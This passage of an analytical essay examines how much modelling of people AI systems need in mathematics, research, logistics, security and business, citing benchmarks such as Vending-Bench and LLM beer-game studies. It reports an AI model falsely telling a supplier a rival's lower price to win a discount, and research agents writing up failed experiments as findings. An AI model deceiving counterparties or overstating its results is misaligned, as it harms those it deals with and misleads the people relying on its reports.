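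DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held about 170,000 structures. The network predicted the positions of a protein's atoms, and the error was their distance from the measured positions. The network also used the sequences of related proteins in other species, because parts of a protein that touch tend to evolve together. None of this requires representing a biologist, so the task is grade 0. But the task is also closed, with a fixed kind of input and answer, so it provides little evidence about open-ended research.

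AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, gets closer. It runs in a loop:

1. A person writes a scoring program and a simple first solution, also as a program.
2. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and proposes changes.
3. The computer runs each new program and scores the result.
4. High-scoring programs join the pool from which the next round draws.

Suppose AlphaEvolve is used to pack circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A scoring program checks that no circles overlap and adds up the radii. The language model's justification for an idea doesn't affect the score, which depends only on how well its program packs the circles. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

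AlphaEvolve can search for programs of almost any form, but a person still has to choose how to score them, and in an open-ended project that choice is much of the work. A chemist who scores catalysts only on their first day's output may get one that is useless by the third day. Noticing this problem takes knowledge of catalysts, and knowledge of people only to the extent that someone has to decide how long a catalyst should last.

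### Proofs that a machine can check

Most open problems in mathematics ask for a general proof, so they have no natural score like the sum of the radii. Proofs can instead be checked in Lean, a programming language in which one writes both a statement and its proof as code. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, accepts a step of the proof only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules.

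A human referee reading 200-page proofs might miss a gap in one proof out of ten when the writing is plain, and in three out of ten when the author surrounds the gap with confident prose. An author who wants to get past her therefore has a reason to learn what she skims and which famous names reassure her. The author gains nothing by studying the kernel this way, because its verdict depends only on the steps of the proof. In the sales manager's reward r(s, a, b), b was somebody else's choice, and here it is the referee's verdict. With the kernel, the reward is again r(s, a), so proving a theorem is a one-player game.

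Adamczewski and Bloom used Lean this way. A system had to prove or disprove each of the 68 conjectures in Lean. It had one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could use a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra brought its total to 5 in further attempts, some with larger budgets. Those attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

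One of the five was a question from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem." In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every choice of members has a different sum. Erdős asked whether the largest member of such a set with n members must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra's proof shows that the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades, but Astra did not have to convince any of them for the result to count.

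The checker's developers did have to think about an opponent, namely a submitter who is trying to cheat. Adamczewski and Bloom used a checker called Comparator, which blocks submissions that redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true, declare the result as an axiom, or switch off the kernel's checks. The prover could treat the task as one against nature because Comparator's developers had already done grade 2 modeling of the prover.

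A mechanical checker also can't tell whether the code states the theorem that people care about. Bloom reviewed the formal statements that the researchers had generated automatically for 17 of the problems. Human readers were also needed in September 2026, when OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written paper, as Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

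### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 groups of related results and come from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

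Readers had to check the rest. Within a day or so, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's account that it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts with catching the error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the proofs without a Lean check, which are more than half of the total.

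Outside confirmation has come more slowly than the results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by October 29, many of them through OpenAI's release. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results. On October 26 OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain logic problems. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, two of the people who proposed the hypothesis joined a group to examine the disproof, which comes with a Lean proof, and the group stated that taking part does not certify anything. OpenAI has withheld a third result, a 1,147-page proof about the Yang–Mills theory in physics, while five physicists decide whether they find it convincing.

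The advisory group had warned against this sort of arrangement a day earlier. In its view, firms that choose in advance which mathematicians see a result first create unequal access, borrow the experts' reputations and select reviewers with a bias. The group thus treats the choice of reviewers as a way to influence how a field receives a result, which is grade 3. A published Lean proof reduces that influence because anyone can run the check.

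### Where no such checker exists

Even in mathematics, Lean does not cover everything. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a problem must be stated using the definitions in Lean's mathematical library, or short additions to them, and that a correct argument may rest on standard results not yet in the library. Their benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous open problem, although mathematicians often regard that as settling the question.

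First Proof, another test of AI systems on research mathematics, uses ordinary written proofs. In its second round, thirty expert referees judged 39 submissions without knowing who wrote them, assessing novelty, exposition and citations as well as correctness. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

Tests can catch many faults in software, but only those somebody thought to test for. Outside mathematics and computing, checkers are rarer. Chemists and biologists check claims by experiment, which is slow and expensive, and a measurement does not settle how to interpret it. A chemist can measure whether her catalyst makes ammonia at a lower temperature, but the same data may fit her explanation of why it works and three others. History, philosophy and most of social science have nothing comparable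 to a proof checker. Much of AI research is in between, because automatic scores can measure a model's performance but not whether an experiment answers an interesting question.

### Two papers that their readers rejected

A machine-checked proof may still be nearly useless to other mathematicians. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the proof has a Lean certificate but that apparently no human understands it yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked toward a proof for as long as he has known her, told him that it feels "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". She complained that it names earlier work without explaining its relevance. A writer avoids this problem by predicting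 where readers will get lost, which is cooperative grade 2 modeling.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied AI research, a field in which no automatic check can determine whether a paper is good. They took a central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a prediction model was built for. An AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and access to the open web to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers.

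The agents did all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired processors that kept crashing, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. The authors still rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the first tests failed, and wrote up the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5.

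Some of this looks like a failure to model readers. Kirgis and colleagues write that the agents' planning did not reflect a clear "model" of what the conference expects. Both papers ran over the page limit. The persona paper had no figures in its main text, compared with 15 in the human version, and cited 16 works, compared with 52. David Africa, one of the graders, found the prose so dense and hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done.

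Better evidence suggests that the main failure was poor research judgment. The researchers had already asked the agents to rewrite their papers for readability, and the graders rejected the rewritten versions. The agents had also ordered AI reviews of their drafts, which raised many of the objections that the human graders made later, so they had a fairly good idea of what readers would dislike. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed better data or a new approach. In its final self-review, one agent criticized a 40-line block that argued with hypothetical reviewers. It had written with readers in mind but had no good findings to report.

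The other grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work. That inference would be a mistake even if nobody read the paper.

Either explanation could account for how the agents handled the AI reviews, which listed the most serious flaws among many trivial ones. The agents gave all the flaws similar weight. A researcher can rank flaws by how much a reviewer will mind them, or by how likely each one is to make the conclusion false. Here both rankings would have put the choice of data near the top. One way to separate the two explanations would be to have a skilled human write up the agents' experiments and the agents write up the humans'.

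The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed similarly, but the team has not yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5, so the result may not last. The agents never accepted their own drafts when reviewing them, so it is unclear whether they would have recognized a good paper. One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

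### Races and credit

Being first to make a discovery affects a scientist's career, even though the enzyme, theorem or catalyst is the same whoever finds it. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured this effect in structural biology in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025). Structural biologists deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, usually before they publish, and the archive keeps each structure confidential until its release. Hill and Stein used the archive's dates to find teams that had worked on the same protein at the same time, then compared those who came first with those who came second.

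Teams that lost the race were about 2.5% less likely to publish and 18% less likely to publish in a top-ten journal, and their papers received about 20% fewer citations. Losing teams therefore received less credit for their work, but the winners did not receive all the credit.

This is enough to change how a scientist works. Suppose the chemist's paper is worth 100 today, and another month of tests would make it worth 105. If a rival publishes first, her paper loses a fifth of its value. With a probability q that this happens during the month, waiting is worth

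105 × (1 − 0.2q)

which is more than 100 only if q is below about 24%. To decide, she has to estimate q, which is grade 1. If the rival will speed up on hearing of her progress, she also has to decide what to say at conferences, and that is grade 2 at least.

In a companion paper, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein found that the proteins that looked most important in advance attracted the most competition. Teams finished the structures of those proteins faster, but the structures were of lower quality by the archive's measures. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on being first. This supports the idea that research is essentially a contest with nature rather than with other people, because attention to rivals helped the scientists' careers but seems to have made the structures worse.

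AI systems are now part of these races. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out a milestone result of their own because of a rumored AI proof. Disputes over credit have followed. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude model had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Experiments on the enzyme can't settle this dispute, because it is about who told what to whom.

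The Navier–Stokes result led to a similar dispute. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Experts also told Scientific American that two of the results OpenAI announced in August used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The Lean check does not test whether a proof cites its sources.

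### Can the social stages go to someone else?

Defenders of the exception can accept all this and reply that a laboratory could give the hypotheses, experiments and proofs to the AI system and leave the rest to people. Something like this has already happened. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that, for its August results, the model found the arguments, humans worked with the model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. In the Erdős benchmark, Bloom chose the problems and Comparator checked the answers, so the system did not need to predict what anyone would think.

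Critics reply that choosing problems and persuading colleagues are part of doing science well. Adamczewski and Bloom expect the impact of their results on mathematics to depend on whether human experts understand the solutions. Infobae cites the mathematician Melissa Lee, who wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favorite problems. A system that produces a result its field can't use has done only part of the chemist's job.

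The division works well when a person supplies the question and a machine can check the answer. Without a checker, the standard of evidence is what people in the field find convincing, and even the lab work requires some knowledge of that standard. Most of this is grade 1 knowledge, such as which controls an experiment needs and which datasets nobody trusts. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had much of this knowledge but still failed to meet the standard.

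Dividing the work also creates a backlog of results that people have to read. OpenAI said an October result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time on average, while experts may need months to understand the results. That gap is a reason to have the systems explain the results as well. The systems may also be starting to choose the problems. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the October questions itself, and OpenAI did not answer when a reporter asked.

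A laboratory can fairly easily reserve the grade 3 work for its own staff, because a system can run an experiment without writing the funding application for it. Explanation is harder to reserve for staff, because people must understand a proof before they can explain it, and nobody understood some of the October proofs when OpenAI published them.

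## How much modeling of people do engineering design and logistics require?

Engineers and logistics planners can treat people as numbers for much of their work. Mathematicians call the closed part of the dispatcher's job the vehicle routing problem. Each stop i has a demand dᵢ, each van can carry Q boxes, and driving from stop i to stop j takes cᵢⱼ minutes. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if some van drives straight from i to j, and 0 otherwise. The task is to

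minimize Σ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

while visiting every stop once and keeping the demands on each van's route at or below Q. The clinics appear only as the numbers dᵢ, so this is grade 1 at most. The problem is hard because there are so many possible routes. A single van could visit forty stops in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ different orders, and knowing the clinics' staff better would not shorten the list much.

Component design is similar. An engineer designing a bracket considers its load, weight and cost, and needs to consider people only if they will lean on it. Even then, the engineer can look up how hard people lean. Treating people as a fixed load occasionally fails. London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed from side to side. The engineers had allowed for the walkers' weight, but people walking on a moving deck adjust their steps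 to keep their balance, and those steps made the deck sway more. This only just counts as a grade 2 problem, because the load depended on the design. The engineers fitted dampers to stop the sway, and could then treat walkers as a fixed load again.

### A road that makes everyone late

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described a case in which a planner would go badly wrong by treating the number of drivers on each route as fixed. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning, through either A or B. The link from Start to A takes T/100 minutes when T cars use it, and the link from A to End always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same links in the opposite order, 45 minutes to B and then T/100 minutes to End. If one route were faster, drivers would switch to it, so they split evenly and each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

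The city then builds a road from A to B so short that driving it takes no time. A planner who relies on the traffic counts of 2,000 cars on each of the two variable links calculates that a trip using the new road will take 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. This is true for the first driver who tries it. But the link from Start to A takes at most 40 minutes even with all 4,000 cars on it, which is less than the 45 minutes from Start to B, so every driver goes to A. From A, the new road and the link from B to End also take at most 40 minutes, compared with 45 on the old link. All 4,000 drivers therefore use both variable links, and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody can do better by switching alone, because either old route now takes 85 minutes.

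The planner's counts were accurate only until the road opened, so relying on them was the same mistake the sales manager made by relying on the rival's past bids. But nobody is trying to defeat the planner, and the drivers are not trying to delay each other.

Avoiding the mistake takes a very simple form of grade 2 modeling. The planner needs to assume only that drivers take the fastest route they can find, and can calculate the rest. In practice people also make extra trips when a road gets faster, so the figure of 4,000 would change too.

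The new road could help slightly if drivers cooperated. If 500 of them used it and 1,750 took each of the old routes, the average trip would take about 64.7 minutes, 19 seconds less than before the city built it. But the 500 would need only 45 minutes and everyone else 67.5, so the others would soon join them. The city could prevent this with a toll on the new road worth 22.5 minutes of a driver's time. That counts as grade 3, because the city sets the toll to change what drivers do. It still requires much less modeling of people than lobbying does, since the city needs to know only how much drivers would pay to save time.

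### The beer game

In a supply chain, the people who respond to a planner are mostly partners. The standard demonstration is the beer game, a simulation MIT developed to teach management students. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman 1987, final version 1989) analyzes how people play it.

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships beer to the next player down the chain and decides how much to order from the next one up. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case that a player owes but can't deliver costs $1 a week. The team tries to minimize its total cost, but the players may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Only customer demand changes during the game, rising from four cases a week to eight in week 5 and staying there.

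The 11 teams in Sterman's sample had costs averaging ten times those of a simple ordering formula. Customers' orders rose by four cases, but the factories' orders rose by 28, to a peak of 32. This pattern, in which orders swing more widely at each firm up the supply chain, is called the bullwhip effect. It starts when the retailer runs short and orders extra to catch up. The wholesaler mistakes the extra for a lasting rise in demand, runs short, and orders even more.

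Sterman fitted each player's behavior with a formula:

order = expected demand + α (S′ − stock − β × goods on order)

S′ is a target, α is the share of the shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of the goods already on order that the player takes into account. A careful player has β = 1, but the average β was 0.34. One factory player had α = 0.65 and β = 0. If such a player is 20 cases short and deliveries take three weeks, the player orders 13 extra cases in each of those weeks, so 39 cases are on their way to fill a gap of 20. Sterman compares this to a diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

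So most of what went wrong was that players forgot their own orders, which they could have remembered without thinking about anyone else. Sterman's benchmark is the same formula with α = 1, β = 1 and a constant demand forecast. It contains no model of the other players' reasoning, and its costs were a tenth of the players'. But the comparison favors the benchmark, because Sterman chose its numbers by simulating this particular game, and all four positions used it, so none had to cope with a partner who panicked.

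Human players have to cope with such partners. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that the effect persists even when every player knows the distribution of customer demand. A distributor who knows what customers buy still doesn't know what the wholesaler will order. Players also misjudged the cause. When Sterman asked players afterward to sketch customer demand, most drew a large wave, which the players themselves had caused, and many were shocked to learn that customer demand had been almost flat.

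### Language models run the brewery

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put a language model in each of the four positions and compared the results with those of more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. The study extends work they described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025. Without special preparation, GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the student teams', and Qwen-3 4B, a much smaller model than today's leading ones, had costs 77% lower. The best setup, which added a spending limit and shared data, had costs 80% lower.

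Total costs varied widely from game to game. Qwen's averaged 1,585 over 30 identical games but reached 2,847 in the worst one. GPT-5 mini's averaged 3,927 and reached 8,644. In another test, orders differed from run to run even though customers bought exactly four cases every week. The differences were small at the retailer and grew toward the factory. Having the model answer each question 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help, so the cause was probably not random noise in individual answers. Long and colleagues blame the models' ordering habits, such as overreacting to backlogs and neglecting goods on order. Neglecting goods on order was also the main mistake Sterman's players made.

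Limiting each agent's spending reduced costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, simply by blocking the panic orders. Training Qwen on many simulated games, with rewards for orders that lowered costs, worked better. Qwen's average cost fell from 1,585 to 952 and its worst result to 1,353.

During this training, copies of one model filled all four positions, so it was self-play in a cooperative game. In Hanabi, self-play produced private codes that outside players couldn't understand. A message that is only a number of cases leaves less room for a code, but the gains come from games among copies, so we can't tell from them how the trained model would do between a human retailer and a human distributor. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs, orders became only a little steadier and some were still extreme.

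Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran a similar game with DeepSeek and GPT models, in which each agent tried to minimize its own cost. Demand varied randomly between zero and eight cases, with a known distribution, but the variance of orders still rose by 74% to 82% along the chain. They then replaced one of the weaker agents upstream of the retailer with a stronger reasoning model. Its costs fell, but the chain's total cost rose. A simple rule that tracks recent demand, without a language model, showed no statistically significant bullwhip effect. This suggests that a sound ordering rule followed by every firm works better for the chain than improved reasoning by one firm.

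The two studies differ on how much information the agents should get. Jiang and colleagues found that sharing stock and backlog figures along the chain made orders steadier for every model they tried. In Long and colleagues' games, sharing current customer demand helped every model, but sharing inventory data helped little and often made the swings worse. The models, the demand patterns and the agents' goals all differed, so either finding may depend on the setup.

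Real supply chains also have separate owners, who may exaggerate their needs. Suppose a supplier has 600 boxes of gloves for ten clinics that need 100 each, and divides them in proportion to orders. If one clinic orders 200, it gets 109 boxes and the others get about 55. Once every clinic realizes this, they all order 200, each gets the same 60 boxes it would have got if all had ordered 100, and the supplier thinks demand has doubled. Dividing the gloves according to last year's purchases removes the reason to exaggerate, although clinics may then buy too much this year to get a bigger share next year. The supplier needs grade 2 modeling to choose the sharing rule, but can then mostly go back to treating orders as numbers.

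### Driving among people

A large part of engineering a self-driving car is making it fit in with other people. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that self-play does not favor either side of the road. A program trained with copies of itself may also drive closer to other cars than people find comfortable, because the copies react exactly as it does.

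Researchers trained simulated cars by self-play, with a small penalty for departing from human driving. The penalty resembles the one in Diplodocus, the Diplomacy program, and relied on only 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then tested the program on 10,000 new traffic scenes. With copies of itself in the other cars, the program collided 6.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for a program trained by plain self-play. When the other cars followed recordings of human drivers, the rates were 14.7% and 27.3%. Plain self-play looked nearly as good until it was tested with human driving, as happened with human partners in Overcooked and Hanabi. Imitation alone was not enough either, since a program trained only to copy human drivers reached its destination in just 44% of the scenes with recorded drivers.

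These collision rates would be unacceptable on a real road, and the test is artificial. The recorded cars follow their tracks whatever the program does, so they never brake to avoid a crash. The test therefore rewards grade 1 knowledge, of how people usually drive. Real drivers respond to other cars, and a car that edges toward a gap so that the driver behind will let it in is at grade 3, since it is influencing someone. But it only needs to predict what that driver will do about the gap in the next few seconds. This fits Carlsmith's doubt that self-driving cars have strategic awareness.

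### Murphy's computer and Satan's

None of the people discussed so far wants the bridge to sway or the delivery to fail. Safety engineering deals with accidents, while security engineering deals with people who want to cause harm or get something for nothing.

*Programming Satan's Computer*, a paper by Anderson and Needham from the mid-1990s, compares two kinds of machine. They correspond to Wiener's two devils, and each now has its own branch of engineering. Most engineers work on Murphy's computer, named after the law that anything that can go wrong will. This machine is more or less sound, but the program on it probably has mistakes. Designers of cryptographic protocols, which are short exchanges of messages that prove who is who, have to assume that an enemy controls the network. They work on Satan's computer, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient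 possible moment."

Random failure and sabotage require different methods because a saboteur looks for weak points. If a valve and its backup each fail independently once in 1,000 uses, both fail together once in a million uses. A saboteur who can reach one valve can probably reach the other, so the one-in-a-million figure doesn't apply to sabotage.

Anderson and Needham describe a case at one of Britain's largest banks. The bank wanted its cash machines to work at night while its main computers were busy, so it stored each customer's PIN, encrypted, on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number, so a criminal with a card-encoding machine was able to change the account number on his own card to someone else's, type his own PIN, and withdraw the victim's money. Wear and tear would almost never turn one valid account number into another while leaving the PIN intact,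 so a safety engineer could reasonably ignore the possibility, but the criminal made the change deliberately and taught others to do the same.

Security protocols are hard to get right even for experts who have an enemy in mind. Needham and Schroeder published one in 1978 with a flaw that went unnoticed for 17 years. If Alice contacts a dishonest user, Charlie, he can pass her messages on to Bob, who then believes that he is talking to Alice. Anderson and Needham compare this to playing two chess grandmasters by post and sending each one's moves to the other. The fix is to include the people's names in the messages.

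Paulson, who knew Needham, recalls in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (2022) that this criticism annoyed Needham. The 1978 paper assumed an intruder who could alter, copy and replay any message on the network, but not one who was also a legitimate user whom Alice might choose to contact.

The dispute is about which enemy the protocol should have withstood. A protocol designer needs to know what the intruder can do, but not what the intruder is like. The dispatcher with the bag of marbles did not need to know the thief either, but that thief had only two possible moves. A protocol designer has to list the possible moves, and a proof of security covers only those on the list. After that, much of the remaining work is logic. In Anderson and Needham's experience, most of the effort went into stating the protocol formally, and any bug was then usually obvious.

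Surveys of banking systems and electricity meters, which Anderson and Needham cite, found that the great majority of security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design and management. One prepaid electricity meter used tokens that customers bought in a shop. The designers protected the amount of money on the token but not the code for the price, so a token with the price set to a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour would keep a meter running almost forever.

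### Thieves and suppliers

Logistics has a similar problem. A shipper can ask several trucking firms for a price and take the cheapest, which works as long as every firm intends to deliver. But cargo thieves sometimes pose as trucking firms, and a thief who plans to keep the goods can quote any price. If honest firms ask for between $900 and $1,100 and the thief asks for $700, a program that minimizes cost will choose the thief. Ignoring opponents is worse here than ignoring the weather, because the rule of taking the lowest price attracts thieves. The shipper can insist on registered firms, but then the thief has a reason to use a registered firm's name and papers.

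Bargaining with suppliers is a more ordinary part of the job, and it is mixed-motive. Suppose a bracket costs a supplier $70 to make and is worth $100 to the buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off, but they have to agree on how to split the $30. Each side wants to know the other's limit and has a reason to mislead the other about its own, so an AI buyer might lie to suppliers if nobody stopped it. This is grade 3 work because each side is trying to change what the other will accept.

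A buyer can avoid some of the need to predict how a supplier will bargain by doing engineering work that requires less modeling of people. If an engineer redesigns a bracket so that a second firm can make it for $80, the first firm can no longer hold out for much more than $80, however well it bargains.

The buyer can also choose the rules. In a second-price auction, suppliers submit sealed bids, and the lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest bid. The firm with costs of $70 has no reason to bid more than $70, because its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid. The buyer can therefore treat the bids as the suppliers' true costs without studying the bidders, and buys the bracket for $80. The auction fails if the suppliers secretly agree to bid high. It also doesn't suit a part that only one firm can make, or a supplier whose goodwill the buyer will need for the next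 ten years, so some bargaining remains.

### Can someone else handle the opponents?

Most of the hours spent on engineering design and logistics planning probably go to work at grades 0 and 1. Grade 2 modeling is needed where many people use the same thing or where firms depend on each other's orders, and it is usually narrow. The road planner's model covers one choice that drivers make, and Sterman's ordering formula covers even less. The first section's warning was that a system that predicts responses well has most of what it needs to influence people. This applies to the road planner too, but only for routes and tolls.

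Grade 3 and genuine opponents are concentrated in purchasing, fraud and security, which are often separate departments already. Handing this work to someone else works well when that person can turn what they know about opponents into a fixed rule. The spending limit on the beer-game agents is one such rule, though it guards against panic rather than theft. An auction format or a list of approved trucking firms similarly lets a planning system treat the rest of the problem as having no opponents.

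Ordinary design decisions create openings for opponents. The bank's cash machines became vulnerable because the bank wanted them to work overnight, which sounds like a matter for the operations department. A security specialist who checked only the encryption would have found nothing wrong. The specialist has to examine the whole design, and re-examine it whenever it changes or thieves find a new trick.

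That makes the separation slower and more expensive, but the designer's work need not change much. A specialist might tell the designer that the PIN must be tied to the account number, and the designer can meet that requirement just as they would meet a limit on weight or cost. In the end, the bank chose a blunter solution and made its machines check every withdrawal online.

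## How much modeling of rivals does business competition require?

The sales manager can't leave opponents to a specialist, as an engineer or a dispatcher often can, because the job is to beat the rival. Even so, the manager spends much of the week forecasting orders and answering the hospital's questions. To find out how much of a firm's profit comes from understanding its competitors, researchers would have to run the firm once with them and once without. They can't do this with a real firm, but they can get close with a simulated one.

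*Vending-Bench* (2025) introduced a simulation in which an AI model runs a vending machine. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, wanted to see whether models stay coherent over a long period, so it kept each step very simple. Performance still often deteriorated. The company has since replaced the simulation with a harder version, whose rules appear in *Vending-Bench 2*.

The model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make money. It pays $2 a day for the machine's spot, and the run ends early if it misses the payment more than ten days in a row. The model searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves deliveries from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. Sales vary with the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. According to its instructions, the model will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of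 the year. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

### A machine with no competitors

This version has no competing machine, but the task still involves dealing with suppliers who have their own interests. Some quote unreasonable prices, or agree to one deal and then switch to a worse one. Even honest suppliers bargain for as much as they can get, and a trusted one may go out of business.

The people who buy the snacks need less modeling. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, a November 2026 article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, quoted Claude Fable 5.2 recalling the benchmark's paper mid-run. As the model remembered it, every product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity (how sharply sales fall when the price rises). Those are fixed statistics, so pricing for these customers is grade 1 work, like the dispatcher's estimate of how long a clinic takes to unload a van.

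Bargaining with suppliers is grade 3, and a lot of money depends on it. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus 5.5 then falsely told a second supplier that the first one charged $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. On a machine that sells 30 sodas a day, paying 35 cents less per can saves about $3,800 a year. Opus 5.5's average final balance was $9,235.

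Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text it could see then) or if its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. GPT-6 Astra never lied by this standard, and it has the highest average in the table, $15,515. Good bargaining evidently doesn't require false claims. A buyer can also move a supplier with a real competing quote or a larger order, though both still require some idea of what the supplier will accept.

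### Adding rivals

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each is scored separately. In the July 2026 round, the models knew the other operators were AI systems but saw them only under human pseudonyms. They could also report each other to a management address. Every report got an automatic reply, and management never intervened.

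Published averages from both versions are available for five models. The September figures below come from Andon Labs. The July figures for the Arena are approximate and come from TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarized news coverage of that round.

| Model | Rivals in the Arena | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
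| GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All five models earned less with rivals beside them, but the drop doesn't measure how much modeling of rivals the Arena requires. Customers have three machines to choose from, so each machine would probably sell less even if the other two had fixed prices and nobody running them. The three September machines together made $26,554, about 1.8 times what the best of them made alone, so customers aren't simply split three ways. The models also spend part of the year writing to each other, which may leave them less attention for stocking their machines.

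The samples are small as well. Andon Labs' leaderboard gives a margin of error of $2,094 for Opus 5's average, and the September round had only four games. Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran alone but finished slightly behind it in the Arena. This might mean that handling rivals is a separate skill, but a gap of about $400 is too small to show it. A better test would run a model first beside two machines with fixed prices and then beside two whose operators respond to it. The difference between the two results would be a much better estimate of the value of modeling the operators.

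Some press reports gave Opus 5 the wrong Arena balance. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both attributed the $11,182 to a year of competition, but the figure comes from the version without rivals. Andon Labs lists $11,181.87 on that version's leaderboard, and Inc. Russia describes it as the average of five solo runs. TechRepublic's article also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won the Arena round, which it could not have done with $7,400 if Opus 5 had made $11,182.

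### Price floors and broken truces

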